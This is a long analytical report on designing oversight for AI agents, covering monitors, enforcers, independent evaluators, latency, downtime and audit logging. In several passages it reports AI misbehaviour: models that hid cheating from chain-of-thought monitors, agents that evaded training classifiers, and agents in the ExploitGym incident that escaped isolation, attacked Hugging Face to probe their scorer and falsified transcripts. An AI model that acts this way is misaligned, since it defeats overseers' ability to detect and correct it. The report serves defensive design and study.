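In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. The monitor is built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model, so the same company developed both the monitor and the agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor reads the agents' tool calls and written reasoning after each session and refers suspicious cases to people. Over five months it covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none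 of the highest severity.

There is a good argument for this choice. A strong model can follow long technical sessions that a weaker one would misread, and a lower miss rate can outweigh a higher correlation between errors. The monitor also has to judge whether the agent went beyond what the user wanted, while the agent is trying to finish the work. That difference alone should expose some mistakes, much as people notice errors in their own writing when they go back to edit it.

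But related models may still share a mistaken idea of what is acceptable. If an agent treats uploading a file to a public website as part of its job, a monitor with similar training may accept the upload for the same reason. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. The experiment used exam questions, so it shows that the risk is real but not how large it is for coding agents.

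Tarre reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged everything that employees had reported themselves. This is reassuring about obvious problems, but it is much weaker evidence about the monitor's overall miss rate, because employees and the monitor may both overlook subtle problems, which would be another case of correlated errors. To estimate the miss rate, OpenAI would need people to examine a random sample of the sessions the monitor didn't flag.

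OpenAI also runs several monitors over each session, including some based on older models. This protects against faults that only one version has. It probably protects less against beliefs that all the versions share, given the higher correlations within model families in *SynthAVE*.

### What makes errors differ

Two checkers that are otherwise alike can make different mistakes if they see different information. Wu and Gong's Sentinel could look up who was allowed to see each document, so it caught violations that a content filter missed. In the case of the false auditor, the letter cannot fool a checker that receives only the recipient's address and the label "customer list". There is also a case for giving overseers a fuller view, and the company can do both by giving one checker the whole exchange and another only information that outsiders cannot write.

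For agents, the best direct evidence supports using overseers with different methods. Yang's rules and language models erred almost independently on the main test set, and in Jing's benchmark the sandbox stopped most of the bypass attempts that the rules had let through. For example, the sandbox still restricts a command that has been reworded to get past a text-matching rule. Overseers that use different methods often also use different information, as Anthropic's probe does, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

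The evidence on training data is more limited. Models that learn from the same text could well acquire the same misconceptions, but none of these studies varied only the training data. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* varied the training seed, which sets the random choices made during training, and the shared errors remained.

Using checkers from different developers helps in some studies, though usually not much. If two checkers each miss 10% of harmful actions, both would miss 5.8% of them at the correlation *SynthAVE* reports within a model family, and 4.1% at the correlation it reports across families. At the typical correlation Yang reports between rules and a language model, 0.014, both would miss 1.1%. The three correlations come from different tasks, so only the large gap between 1.1% and the other two figures deserves much weight.

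A company that pays for two different models should check which ones it receives. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one judge, but the provider served Opus 4.8 instead for 50 of 112 batches.

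## What does separation cost in delay, downtime and errors between components?

Overseers are "separate" here if they run as different processes or services that exchange messages, regardless of who owns them or which models they use. Every message takes time, and a service may be down when the agent needs an answer. A company that separates its overseers also has to keep their settings consistent, because two services can hold different versions of a fact that a single program would store once.

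### How long one check takes

Fixed rules inside the agent's own process add almost no delay. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) gives a median of 0.009 milliseconds (ms) for a policy check in its toolkit, and 99% of checks finish within 0.032 ms. Adding a trust check, a privilege check and a tamper-evident audit record raises these figures to 0.069 ms and 0.416 ms. The audit record accounts for about two-thirds of the higher median. Microsoft's advertised "under 0.1 ms" therefore covers only the policy engine. These are Microsoft's figures for its own product, from a test with no network or disk access.

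The check still takes well under a millisecond when the rules run in a separate process on the same machine. AI Agent Assembly's *PolicyService CheckAction RPC*, also a developer's own benchmark, reports a round trip of about 0.08 ms.

Calls to other services usually take several milliseconds. *Securing the Agent* (2026) measured about 19 ms for an access check on a document search. The round trip to an authorization server took 14 ms of that, and evaluating the rules took less than 1 ms. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway at PayPal that checks calls to AI models. The gateway added a median of 4 ms, and at most 11 ms for 99% of requests. Test conditions were favourable, because all the simulated users shared one credential and the gateway could authenticate them from memory.

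Delays measured in a test program can be far shorter than those in a real product. In *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), a content check took 0.005 to 0.007 ms in an in-memory test but 3.68 ms in the product, where writing an audit record to the database took 6.34 ms. Delays can also grow with use. Looking up a fresh approval in Jing's system took 164 ms once the log had 50,000 lines, which Jing estimates a deployment could reach within a month or two. Reading the log from the end cut this to 0.83 ms.

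Checks by a language model are slower by another factor of ten to a thousand. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) measured 0.15 seconds for a small model that returns only "safe" or "unsafe", and 1.57 seconds for one that also gives a reason and can ask the user a question. The model in *StepGuard* (2026) took 0.6 seconds. The guard in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), which can send a plan back to the agent for revision, added 5.1 seconds per step on average and 24 seconds at most.

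The table multiplies these figures by 50, for a task with 50 tool calls and one check before each.

| Check | Delay per call | Delay over 50 calls | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the agent's process | 0.009 ms | 0.4 ms | Microsoft (vendor) |
| Rules in another process on the same machine | 0.08 ms | 4 ms | AI Agent Assembly (vendor) |
| Gateway service | 4 ms | 0.2 seconds | Sasidharan and colleagues (PayPal's own gateway) |
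| Access check with an authorization server | 19 ms | 1 second | *Securing the Agent* |
| Language model, bare verdict | 0.15 seconds | 7.5 seconds | *SAFETY SENTRY* |
| Language model | 0.6 seconds | 30 seconds | *StepGuard* |
| Language model that gives reasons | 1.57 seconds | 79 seconds | *SAFETY SENTRY* |
| Language model that can return plans for revision | 5.1 seconds | 4 minutes 15 seconds | *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* |

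The tests used different hardware and tasks, so only large differences in delay are informative. The agent in *SAFETY SENTRY* needed 3.75 seconds per step, so a 50-step task would take just over three minutes. Moving a rule check to a separate service would lengthen that task by about half a percent at most. A language-model check that gives reasons would lengthen it by 42%, whether it ran separately or inside a combined component. Delay is therefore a weak argument against separate services, though it is a strong one for using language models sparingly.

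Separation becomes slow when the company starts a new process for every call. *Cartograph* (2026) found that its gateway added only 5 ms to a tool call, but starting the tool's server took about 400 ms and the opening exchange of messages another 250 ms. Over 50 calls, startup would take more than half a minute. Keeping the server running between calls avoids nearly all of this delay.

### Checking less often, in parallel or afterwards

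A system can shorten the delay by letting rules settle most cases and sending only the rest to a language model. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a model's verdict takes 1.2 seconds, but the system requests one for only 3.1% of decisions. The average delay per task falls from 2.4 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, partly to avoid the delay. Users can review and undo these edits through version control. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions before they run. It first gives a one-word answer and produces longer reasoning only if that answer is "block".

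In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls, the quick first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. For a task with 50 harmless calls, that is about four wrong blocks per task with the first stage alone, and one in every five tasks with both. The second stage also released some actions that should have stayed blocked, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

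Several checkers can also examine the same action at once. Three models that each take 0.6 seconds would add 90 seconds to the 50-call task if they ran one after another, and a little over 30 seconds if they ran in parallel. Running them in parallel is no less safe as long as the agent waits for all three, but the company can't skip the second and third models when the first one refuses.

Running the check in parallel with the action is riskier. This does little harm when the insurance company's agent reads a file, because the software can hold back the contents until the check finishes. But if the agent emails the customer list to someone, the message may leave in a tenth of a second and the verdict arrive half a second later. The checker can then act only as a monitor, because it cannot recall the email. Checking after the whole task removes the delay entirely but leaves even more time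 for damage.

### Three services in the path

Suppose an agent's action needs an answer from three services, each available 99.9% of the time. If all three fail closed and their outages are independent, the agent can act only when all three are up:

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.997

The remaining 0.3% of the year's 8,760 hours is about 26 hours of blocked work, compared with about 9 hours for one service. If the three share a machine or a cloud provider, many of their outages will coincide and the total will be lower, though shared failures also make attacks harder to catch.

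The comparison also assumes that one combined component would be as reliable as each of the three. If a company simply merged the three programs, a crash in any of them could stop the whole component, and downtime could again approach 26 hours.

Running spare copies of each service reduces downtime much more than merging the services does. If each of the three services had two copies that failed independently, and switching between copies were instant, the three together would block work for less than two minutes a year. Real systems do worse because a bad setting or a faulty update usually reaches every copy. Still, Sasidharan and colleagues report that PayPal's gateway has 99.999% availability by PayPal's own measure, equivalent to about five minutes of downtime a year. A small company may not be able to match that.

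If the enforcer fails open, work continues during an outage without the enforcer's checks. An enforcer that is up 99.9% of the time is down for about 9 hours a year, and the customer list could be sent out unchecked during those hours. An attacker could also cause an outage deliberately, so the danger may be greater than an estimate based on average downtime.

PayPal therefore chose a different response for each kind of failure:

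| What fails | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| The service that checks access | Rejects requests |
| A check for sensitive data | Does not send the request |
| An update to the rules | Keeps the last working version |
| A new spending rule still on trial | Logs the error and lets the request through |
| The service that collects metrics | Lets traffic continue |

Only the checks that protect access or data need to stop the agent when they fail. If the insurance company's monitor and evaluator run outside the path of the action, their outages don't block the agent, and downtime returns to the 9 hours caused by the enforcer alone. Separating the monitor from the enforcer can thus increase availability, because if both ran in one program, a crash in the monitor could stop all outgoing mail.

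When an enforcement point cannot reach the system where administrators edit policy, it can keep applying the last working version of the rules. This is a compromise between failing open and failing closed, because decisions continue but the rules may be out of date. If the company withdraws an agent's access to the customer list during the outage, the agent keeps that access until the update arrives.

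A sidecar can follow the same plan. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes sidecars that apply local rules themselves and pass calls to a central gateway, which applies rules that span several agents, such as a shared budget. Sending every call through the gateway is simpler to operate and audit, but it makes the gateway a single point of failure and a possible bottleneck.

### What changes after approval

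When one component approves an action and another carries it out, the action can change in between. In Jing's first version, an agent could prepare a script, get it approved and then replace its contents. The executor, which runs approved actions, checked only that the description of the action still matched.

Jing's fix ties each approval to the file's exact bytes. The gate records a hash of the file when it makes its decision, and the executor recalculates the hash just before running the file. With this fix, the system blocked 28 of 31 file changes and similar attacks on approvals (90.3%), up from 19 (61.3%). In a test that ran the commands, two of seven such changes deleted a decoy file before the fix, and none ran after it. The file could still change in the brief gap between the second check and the run unless the executor locks it or runs the copy it has just checked.

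Approvals also need to expire after one use. In an earlier version of Jing's system, an agent could use the same approval twice. Adding this limit raised the share of repeat attempts that were blocked from 77.8% to 100%.

An action can become inappropriate after approval, even if its hash still matches. For example, a supplier may cancel an invoice after a manager has approved the payment. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the component carrying out a delegated or delayed action authorize it again at that moment, because circumstances may have changed.

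Combining the components into a single program that decides and acts in one uninterrupted step mostly avoids these problems, but only for automatic decisions. If a person must approve the action, the program has to pause, and the file or invoice can change during the pause.

### When two components hold different rules

Jing's full system refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%), although the gate alone refused none. The gate permitted locations in the agent's workspace and an area for temporary files, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working directory. The sandbox could therefore stop a task that the gate had approved.

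With only 54 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 22%. Jing's model of the sandbox originally blocked 11 tasks, but five of those only read files, which the real sandbox allows.

A disagreement between components is harder to notice when it wrongly allows an action than when it wrongly blocks one. The sandbox refused writes outside the workspace on every disk volume, but it could let an agent delete a file on a volume other than the workspace's. Users will complain if they can't save a file, but nobody reports a wrongly allowed deletion, at least until someone needs the file.

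A company can generate both lists from one source and test that the gate and the sandbox agree. Merging the two components isn't practical, because the operating system has to enforce the sandbox's limits. The manifest in Microsoft's Agent Control Specification similarly defines in one place where, when and how policies apply, because developers otherwise scatter them across prompts, application code, classifiers and policy engines. That claim comes from a vendor with a product to offer, but Jing's two lists are a good example of the problem.

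PayPal does this for two components written in different programming languages. One file defines the fields they exchange, and automated tests on both sides block a release if either component departs from it. Sasidharan and colleagues say this removed a class of bugs that otherwise appeared only in tests of the whole system. Such tests are still necessary for catching some errors. For example, the gateway's proxy silently discarded information from another component because a setting didn't list it as permitted, so every record had blanks where that information belonged.

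### Missing audit records

Several components may also write to the same log. In Jing's original design, simultaneous writers could lose or damage each other's records:

| Simultaneous writers | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Jing then made each writer lock the file, write its record in one operation and wait until the record was on disk. Repeated tests with up to eight writers lost no records, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. A 6 ms write would become 27 ms, and writing would take about 1.4 seconds in total over 50 calls. That small delay is worth accepting to avoid losing nearly a third of the records.

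Ordinary testing could easily have missed the loss, because the log was complete when Jing ran the benchmark one case at a time. The software also skipped damaged lines without a warning, so an auditor would have seen a shorter log with no sign that anything was missing.

PayPal lost usage records for a different reason. Its access-checking service held them in a queue in memory and lost them if the queue filled up, the service shut down or a customer disconnected too early. PayPal moved the final record to the proxy that carries the traffic, which writes an entry even when the access-checking service is down. A proxy crash can now lose only a few seconds of records. This favours having the component that carries out or refuses an action also record it, because that component is least likely to miss it.

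### OpenAI's missing audit logs

A larger loss of logs followed when OpenAI split one service into several in November 2025. One of the new services lacked a setting it needed to publish API Platform logs, so it dropped them for every function that had moved to it. These logs record changes to customers' accounts, such as the creation of an API key, but do not record what agents do.

OpenAI's alerts did not catch this because a second, unrelated fault in the publishing path had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of records. OpenAI opened an incident on 19 February 2026, after customers reported the problem, and deployed a fix just over two hours later.

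The gap affected 18 types of event, including changes to API keys, service accounts, users, projects and rate limits. OpenAI began to reconstruct entries from other data, but it could not recover who had made each change or from which IP address. For six types of update, it could restore only the latest change to each item.

A wrong setting could also have stopped the original single service from publishing, but every audit record would then have disappeared at once, and somebody would probably have noticed sooner. After the split, one part could record nothing while most of the platform looked healthy.

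OpenAI's fixes left the services separate. The company made publishing errors visible, confirmed that its other services were logging correctly, and added separate monitoring in the log-collection system for unexpected drops in each type of event. This monitoring counts what arrives, so it can detect a missing record even if the service that should have sent it reports no error. OpenAI is also adding the identity of the person or key behind a change to its databases, as a second source. It advised customers to consider their own identity and change logs as a secondary source.

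### What separate services gain

One practical reason to accept these drawbacks is that companies change their overseers often, and separate services let them change one without rebuilding the rest. At PayPal, administrators can add a model or change its price without rewriting the access rules, and can update the rules without restarting the gateway. PayPal also replaced its previous gateway one function at a time, and no team had to change its application.

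An enforcer built as a rule engine can run on an ordinary processor, while a language-model monitor usually needs a graphics processor. If the two are separate and the insurance company's traffic doubles, the company can add cheap copies of the enforcer and run the monitor on a sample of sessions, or on all of them overnight. In a combined program, every new copy would also include the model.

An enforcer is easiest to copy when it keeps no memory of earlier requests, and Microsoft says this makes its policy engine easier to scale. An enforcer that relies on a shared record of earlier steps loses some of this advantage, because the record is one more service that can be slow or down.

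Containing failures is the benefit of separation most relevant to safety. If a monitor runs out of memory while reading a very long session, an enforcer in another process can keep blocking forbidden emails. Besides separate credentials and privileges, Yu and colleagues require separate failure domains, meaning that the parts do not fail together. Two services that depend on the same database share a failure domain, because both stop when it does.

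PayPal's gateway runs some jobs inside its proxy and others outside, depending on how quickly each must finish. The service that checks identity, access and budgets runs outside the proxy because it has to query other systems anyway. The code that translates a model's answer between formats runs inside because a single answer can arrive in thousands of pieces. At one millisecond per piece, sending 3,000 pieces to another service would add three seconds to the answer.

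## Should the evaluator be independent of what it evaluates?

Separating the evaluator adds no delay or downtime, and the reason to do it differs from the reasons for separating the other two overseers. If the monitor and the enforcer share a blind spot, some harmful actions get through, and if the evaluator shares it too, the company's own figures show no sign of them.

An evaluator can be independent technically or organisationally. A technically independent evaluator uses different evidence, labels and models from the system it measures. An organisationally independent one belongs to people who don't answer to that system's developers and don't gain from a good result.

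### A monitor that grades itself

Suppose the insurance company's agent takes 10,000 actions in a month and 100 of them are bad. The monitor flags 90 of the bad ones and raises no false alarms. A manager then calculates the catch rate from the monitor's own records, which list only those 90 bad actions. The result is 90/90 = 100%, although the true rate is 90/100 = 90%.

A much worse monitor that flagged only 40 bad actions would also score 40/40 = 100%. A monitor that got worse over time would make the agent look safer, because it would record fewer incidents.

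As with OpenAI's monitor, estimating how many bad actions the monitor missed requires reading a random sample of the actions it didn't flag. In this example, there are 9,910 unflagged actions, and 10 of them are bad. If reviewers read 1,000, they will find one bad action on average, and about a third of the time they will find none. They would have to read about 2,600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

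An evaluator can estimate a monitor's miss rate with less effort by planting bad actions in a test. If the evaluator plants 100 and the monitor flags 90, the miss rate is probably between 5% and 18%. But this estimate applies only to the kinds of bad action the evaluator thought of.

*Early Work on Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, describes a prototype test that measures how well monitors catch agents pursuing a side task and how well agents evade the monitors. The evaluator assigns the side task, so it can check independently of the monitor whether the agent carried it out. Such checks are often difficult. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* points out that evaluators commonly use rough rules to decide whether an agent misbehaved, and that the resulting labelling errors make the monitor's score less reliable.

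An outside evaluator can also depend on its own detector. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and found the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Any cheating METR missed would have counted as skill.

### One classifier in three jobs

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A company that already has a classifier for bad actions may be tempted to use it as the grader, then as the live monitor, and then as the test of whether training worked.

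Suppose the agent takes 100 bad actions per thousand before training. The classifier flags 80 of them and cannot recognise the other 20. Training penalises every flag, and the number of flags falls from 80 to 8. The agent could be behaving better, or it could have switched to bad actions that the classifier doesn't recognise. In the table, a held-out checker, which played no part in training, catches 80% of bad actions, whether or not the classifier recognises them.

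| | Bad actions | Flagged by the classifier used in training | Flagged by the held-out checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| After training, if the agent behaves better | 28 | 8 | 22 |
| After training, if the agent evades the classifier | 100 | 8 | 80 |

The classifier's result is the same in the last two rows, and only the held-out checker's result differs. In the last row, the live monitor has also become nearly useless, missing 92 of every 100 bad actions, up from 20. Its code hasn't changed, but training has changed the agent, which now takes bad actions that this classifier would always have missed.

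This can happen without the agent intending it. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so if evasion is easier to learn than good behaviour, it will tend to produce evasion.

A held-out checker helps only as far as its errors differ from the classifier's, and two language models often make the same errors. It also becomes less reliable with reuse. If the developers train twenty versions of the agent and keep the one that the held-out checker scores highest, they begin to select for that checker's mistakes as well. This selection pressure is far weaker than the pressure from training on a score for every attempt, but an evaluator who reuses one test for years should expect some of it.

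### What has happened when developers trained on the reasoning

The best-known evidence comes from experiments that OpenAI published in March 2025. Researchers used a monitor to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and penalised the model when the monitor found an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating at many of its coding tasks but stopped revealing the plan in its reasoning, so the monitor rarely caught it. The researchers could tell because they also measured the cheating by other means, whereas the training would have appeared successful if they had used only the monitor's figures.

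As of September 2026, OpenAI's stated practice is that automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. But OpenAI discovered that some graders had been able to read it while several recent models were being trained, and published an analysis with evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that evidence.

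The two results are compatible because the 2025 experiments directly penalized what the model wrote about cheating, while letting graders see the reasoning by accident probably puts less pressure on it. Still, Redwood was mainly judging evidence that OpenAI had gathered about its own mistake. The accident is also a good reason for outsiders to check such a policy, since some graders could read the reasoning even though OpenAI had wanted to keep it from them.

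A monitor can read a model's reasoning during training without affecting the reward. OpenAI does its monitoring mainly in two places: frontier training runs and the use of its most advanced models inside the company. Keeping the monitor out of the reward keeps it useful as a measure, provided that people respond to an alarm by fixing the cause. The monitor becomes less useful if they simply discard every run that triggers an alarm, because that selects for runs the monitor doesn't flag.

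Researchers disagree about whether developers should always protect the chain of thought. Some favour process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps as well as good results and may require training on the chain of thought. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that process supervision might be the right approach even if it makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. That position is reasonable, but a developer who takes it gives up a good way to evaluate the agent. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperformed those that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. After process supervision, an evaluator would have to rely less on the reasoning and more on the agent's actions.

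### When agents go after the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a known flaw. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data stored there. During the tests, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack seemed motivated primarily by a wish to understand how the benchmark's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

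The agents had little need of the answers. A mistake had made many agents' tasks impossible, but within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. They treated the scorer as the obstacle because they had concluded from the benchmark's published description that it would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the real scorer would have accepted the flags and recorded cheating as success.

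This is a single incident, and METR had to infer the motive from messages and written reasoning. It had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and lacked a small part of the record. But the finding about the scorer fits the earlier behavior of the agents under investigation, which spent most of their time before the attack looking for ways to fool or tamper with the scoring process.

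A grader therefore needs at least as much protection as an enforcer. The agent should not be able to reach the grader's code, the software it is attacking as a test, or the stored results. Moving the grader to another company would not be enough by itself, since Hugging Face was another company.

The evidence that the grader reads also needs protection. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it checked, though always on a small scale. Transcripts, like the shared record that enforcers consult, must therefore be kept where the agent cannot alter them. METR wrote in its *Updates* on 6 October 2026 that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

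Keeping the scoring method secret offers less protection than it seems to. The agents guessed at the method from a public paper, and their uncertainty gave them a reason to look for more information. Evaluators can sensibly keep the test cases secret, but a grader should still give correct results when the agent knows how the grader works.

An evaluator can take the easy precaution of deliberately including a few impossible tasks. An agent can pass these only by cheating or through a fault in the scorer, and the evaluator can count such passes without relying on any monitor.

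### Why an evaluator needs to be close

Isolation protects an evaluator from the agent, but an evaluator can also have too little access to the system to learn much about it. For example, *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that nobody should regard METR as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude in its early work, because it lacked the access for a proper evaluation and had no right to tell outsiders what it found.

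UK AISI faced a similar limit in April 2026. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a method that gets past the model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. However, UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so it had no result of its own for the version that the public received.

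Internal records matter as much as access to the model. In July 2026 OpenAI tested a new monitor for long-running agents by replaying a small set of past sessions in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI described the remaining misses as low in severity. An outsider would have needed those sessions to run the test. The test also has the weakness of the self-graded monitor, because the set can include only misbehaviour somebody had already noticed.

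Running capable agents on long tasks also takes a lot of computing power. The Hugging Face investigation alone used about $400,000 worth, which OpenAI supplied for free.

One argument for having the evaluator and the live monitor share a judge is that separate judges may apply different standards. Suppose the evaluator treats every email to an outside insurance broker as a leak, although the company's rules allow such emails. It counts 200 permitted emails as bad, along with 100 actions that really are bad. The monitor correctly ignored the 200 emails and caught 90 of the 100 bad actions, so its true catch rate is 90%. The evaluator reports 90/300 = 30%, and the company would then spend effort on a problem it doesn't have.

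The evaluator and the monitor need the same written rules and the same set of human-labelled examples, and the evaluator should test the exact version of the monitor that runs live. But it has to compare the monitor's verdicts with verdicts from a source other than the monitor, at least for a sample large enough to reveal a disagreement.

Working closely with outside testers also carries risks, because each tester is another place where something can go wrong. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had acted outside the intended limits of a test at two of its testing partners. Testers sometimes deliberately lower a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, which can make a weakness in their own controls more serious. METR has had two security incidents this year, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

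### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it. The arrangement is meant to combine closeness to the system with organisational independence, since embedded evaluators have an insider's view but work for an outside employer. Whether it succeeds depends largely on the terms of the placement.

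To investigate an incident, METR asks for the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts or working copies of the environments, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 14 October it added proposals on how developers should treat assessors, including private interviews with employees, timely publication, and openness about what the assessors could not see or had to remove, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

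The agreements so far differ mostly in who controls publication:

| Evaluation in 2026 | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model and its raw chain of thought, used remotely; answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | One researcher each, escorted on site; code, documents and some staff | A broad summary; no right to reveal what OpenAI had removed |
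| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto; narrow removals, which METR may dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

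Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* shows what the second row meant in practice. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a summary. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The exercise probably improved OpenAI's monitoring, but it gave everyone else much less information for judging how well that monitoring works.

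The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo, METR and two other organisations, but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The rules on interviews support him, because Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. These rules keep rumours out of print, but they give OpenAI a good deal of influence over evidence that outsiders can't get any other way.

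Interviews matter more when an evaluator cannot see certain documents. At Anthropic, METR is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. The architecture matters because it affects how much computation a model can do without writing any of it down. Redwood Research has argued that an outside body could verify this property without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report problems to it confidentially. If that is right, an evaluator that can speak freely to staff can do without some documents.

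An evaluator with deeper access learns more than it can publish. In May METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticised the size and wording of a staff survey, and anyone with the report could check those criticisms. In November METR published a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as before, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk were redacted. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on those findings, so its independence matters more than before.

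METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. During the Hugging Face investigation, its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR says this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator that depends on companies to invite it will always face this pressure to some degree, however honest its staff are.

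### What banks do

Banks have already separated the two kinds of independence. They use models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much a portfolio might lose, and an error in one can lose them a great deal of money. In 2011, two American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance saying that the people who validate a model should generally be neither its developers nor its users, and should have no stake in whether it passes.

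Those validators could still be employees of the bank. The regulators saw independence as a way to get the incentives right, and they also wanted validators with enough expertise to find faults and enough standing to get a model changed. The 2011 guidance let developers do some of the testing if an independent party then reviewed it critically. A company that runs agents could similarly let the monitor's developers build the tests, while another team chooses the hidden cases and signs off the result.

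UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the role of METR, an outside evaluator, to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff. He argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company.

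Adding more evaluators would be easier than giving them independence and legal powers. Bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, and the bank doesn't choose them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and negotiate what they may see and publish. METR's six researchers can tell the public that Anthropic removed something without good reason, but they can't make Anthropic put it back.

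## Which parts should be separated and which combined?

A company can keep its evaluator independent and still choose which of the monitor, decision point, enforcement points and log to combine. Supporters of mixed designs want one component to make each decision with all the relevant facts, and enforcement points wherever the agent can act. They keep the records and the evaluation where neither the deciding component nor the enforcement points can reach them. Two parts can have separate processes, credentials, models or administrators, and a mixed design often separates them in only one of these ways.

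### One decision, enforced in four places

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives a detailed design of this kind. A policy engine, which Tallam calls the "reasoning plane", decides whether the agent may act. Four other "planes" carry out its decisions, and most large companies already run them:

- the network, with its firewalls
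- the identity system, which issues logins and temporary credentials
- the endpoint, meaning the machine or container in which the agent runs
- the data systems, which classify records and restrict access to them

The reasoning plane applies written rules rather than using a language model, and it always returns the same decision for the same inputs.

Tallam objects to the usual arrangement, in which the four systems decide separately. Suppose an agent schedules a meeting and notifies the invitees. The firewall checks the connection, the identity system checks the agent's login, the endpoint system checks the machine, and the data system checks the content. None of them checks the agent's plan or the chain of people and agents that passed the task along, so all four can approve an action that nobody in that chain had the authority to delegate.

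The reasoning plane receives the whole chain, the plan, the session's history and its own earlier decisions. It can allow or deny an action, change the request, ask a person, or narrow the agent's permissions. For example, when an agent reads a finance report to summarise it, the reasoning plane can allow the read but withdraw the agent's permission to write outside the company for the rest of the session. The identity system then issues a temporary credential without that permission. If the agent later tries to send the report to an outsider, the attempt fails because the credential doesn't allow it, so the identity system needs no record of the earlier read.

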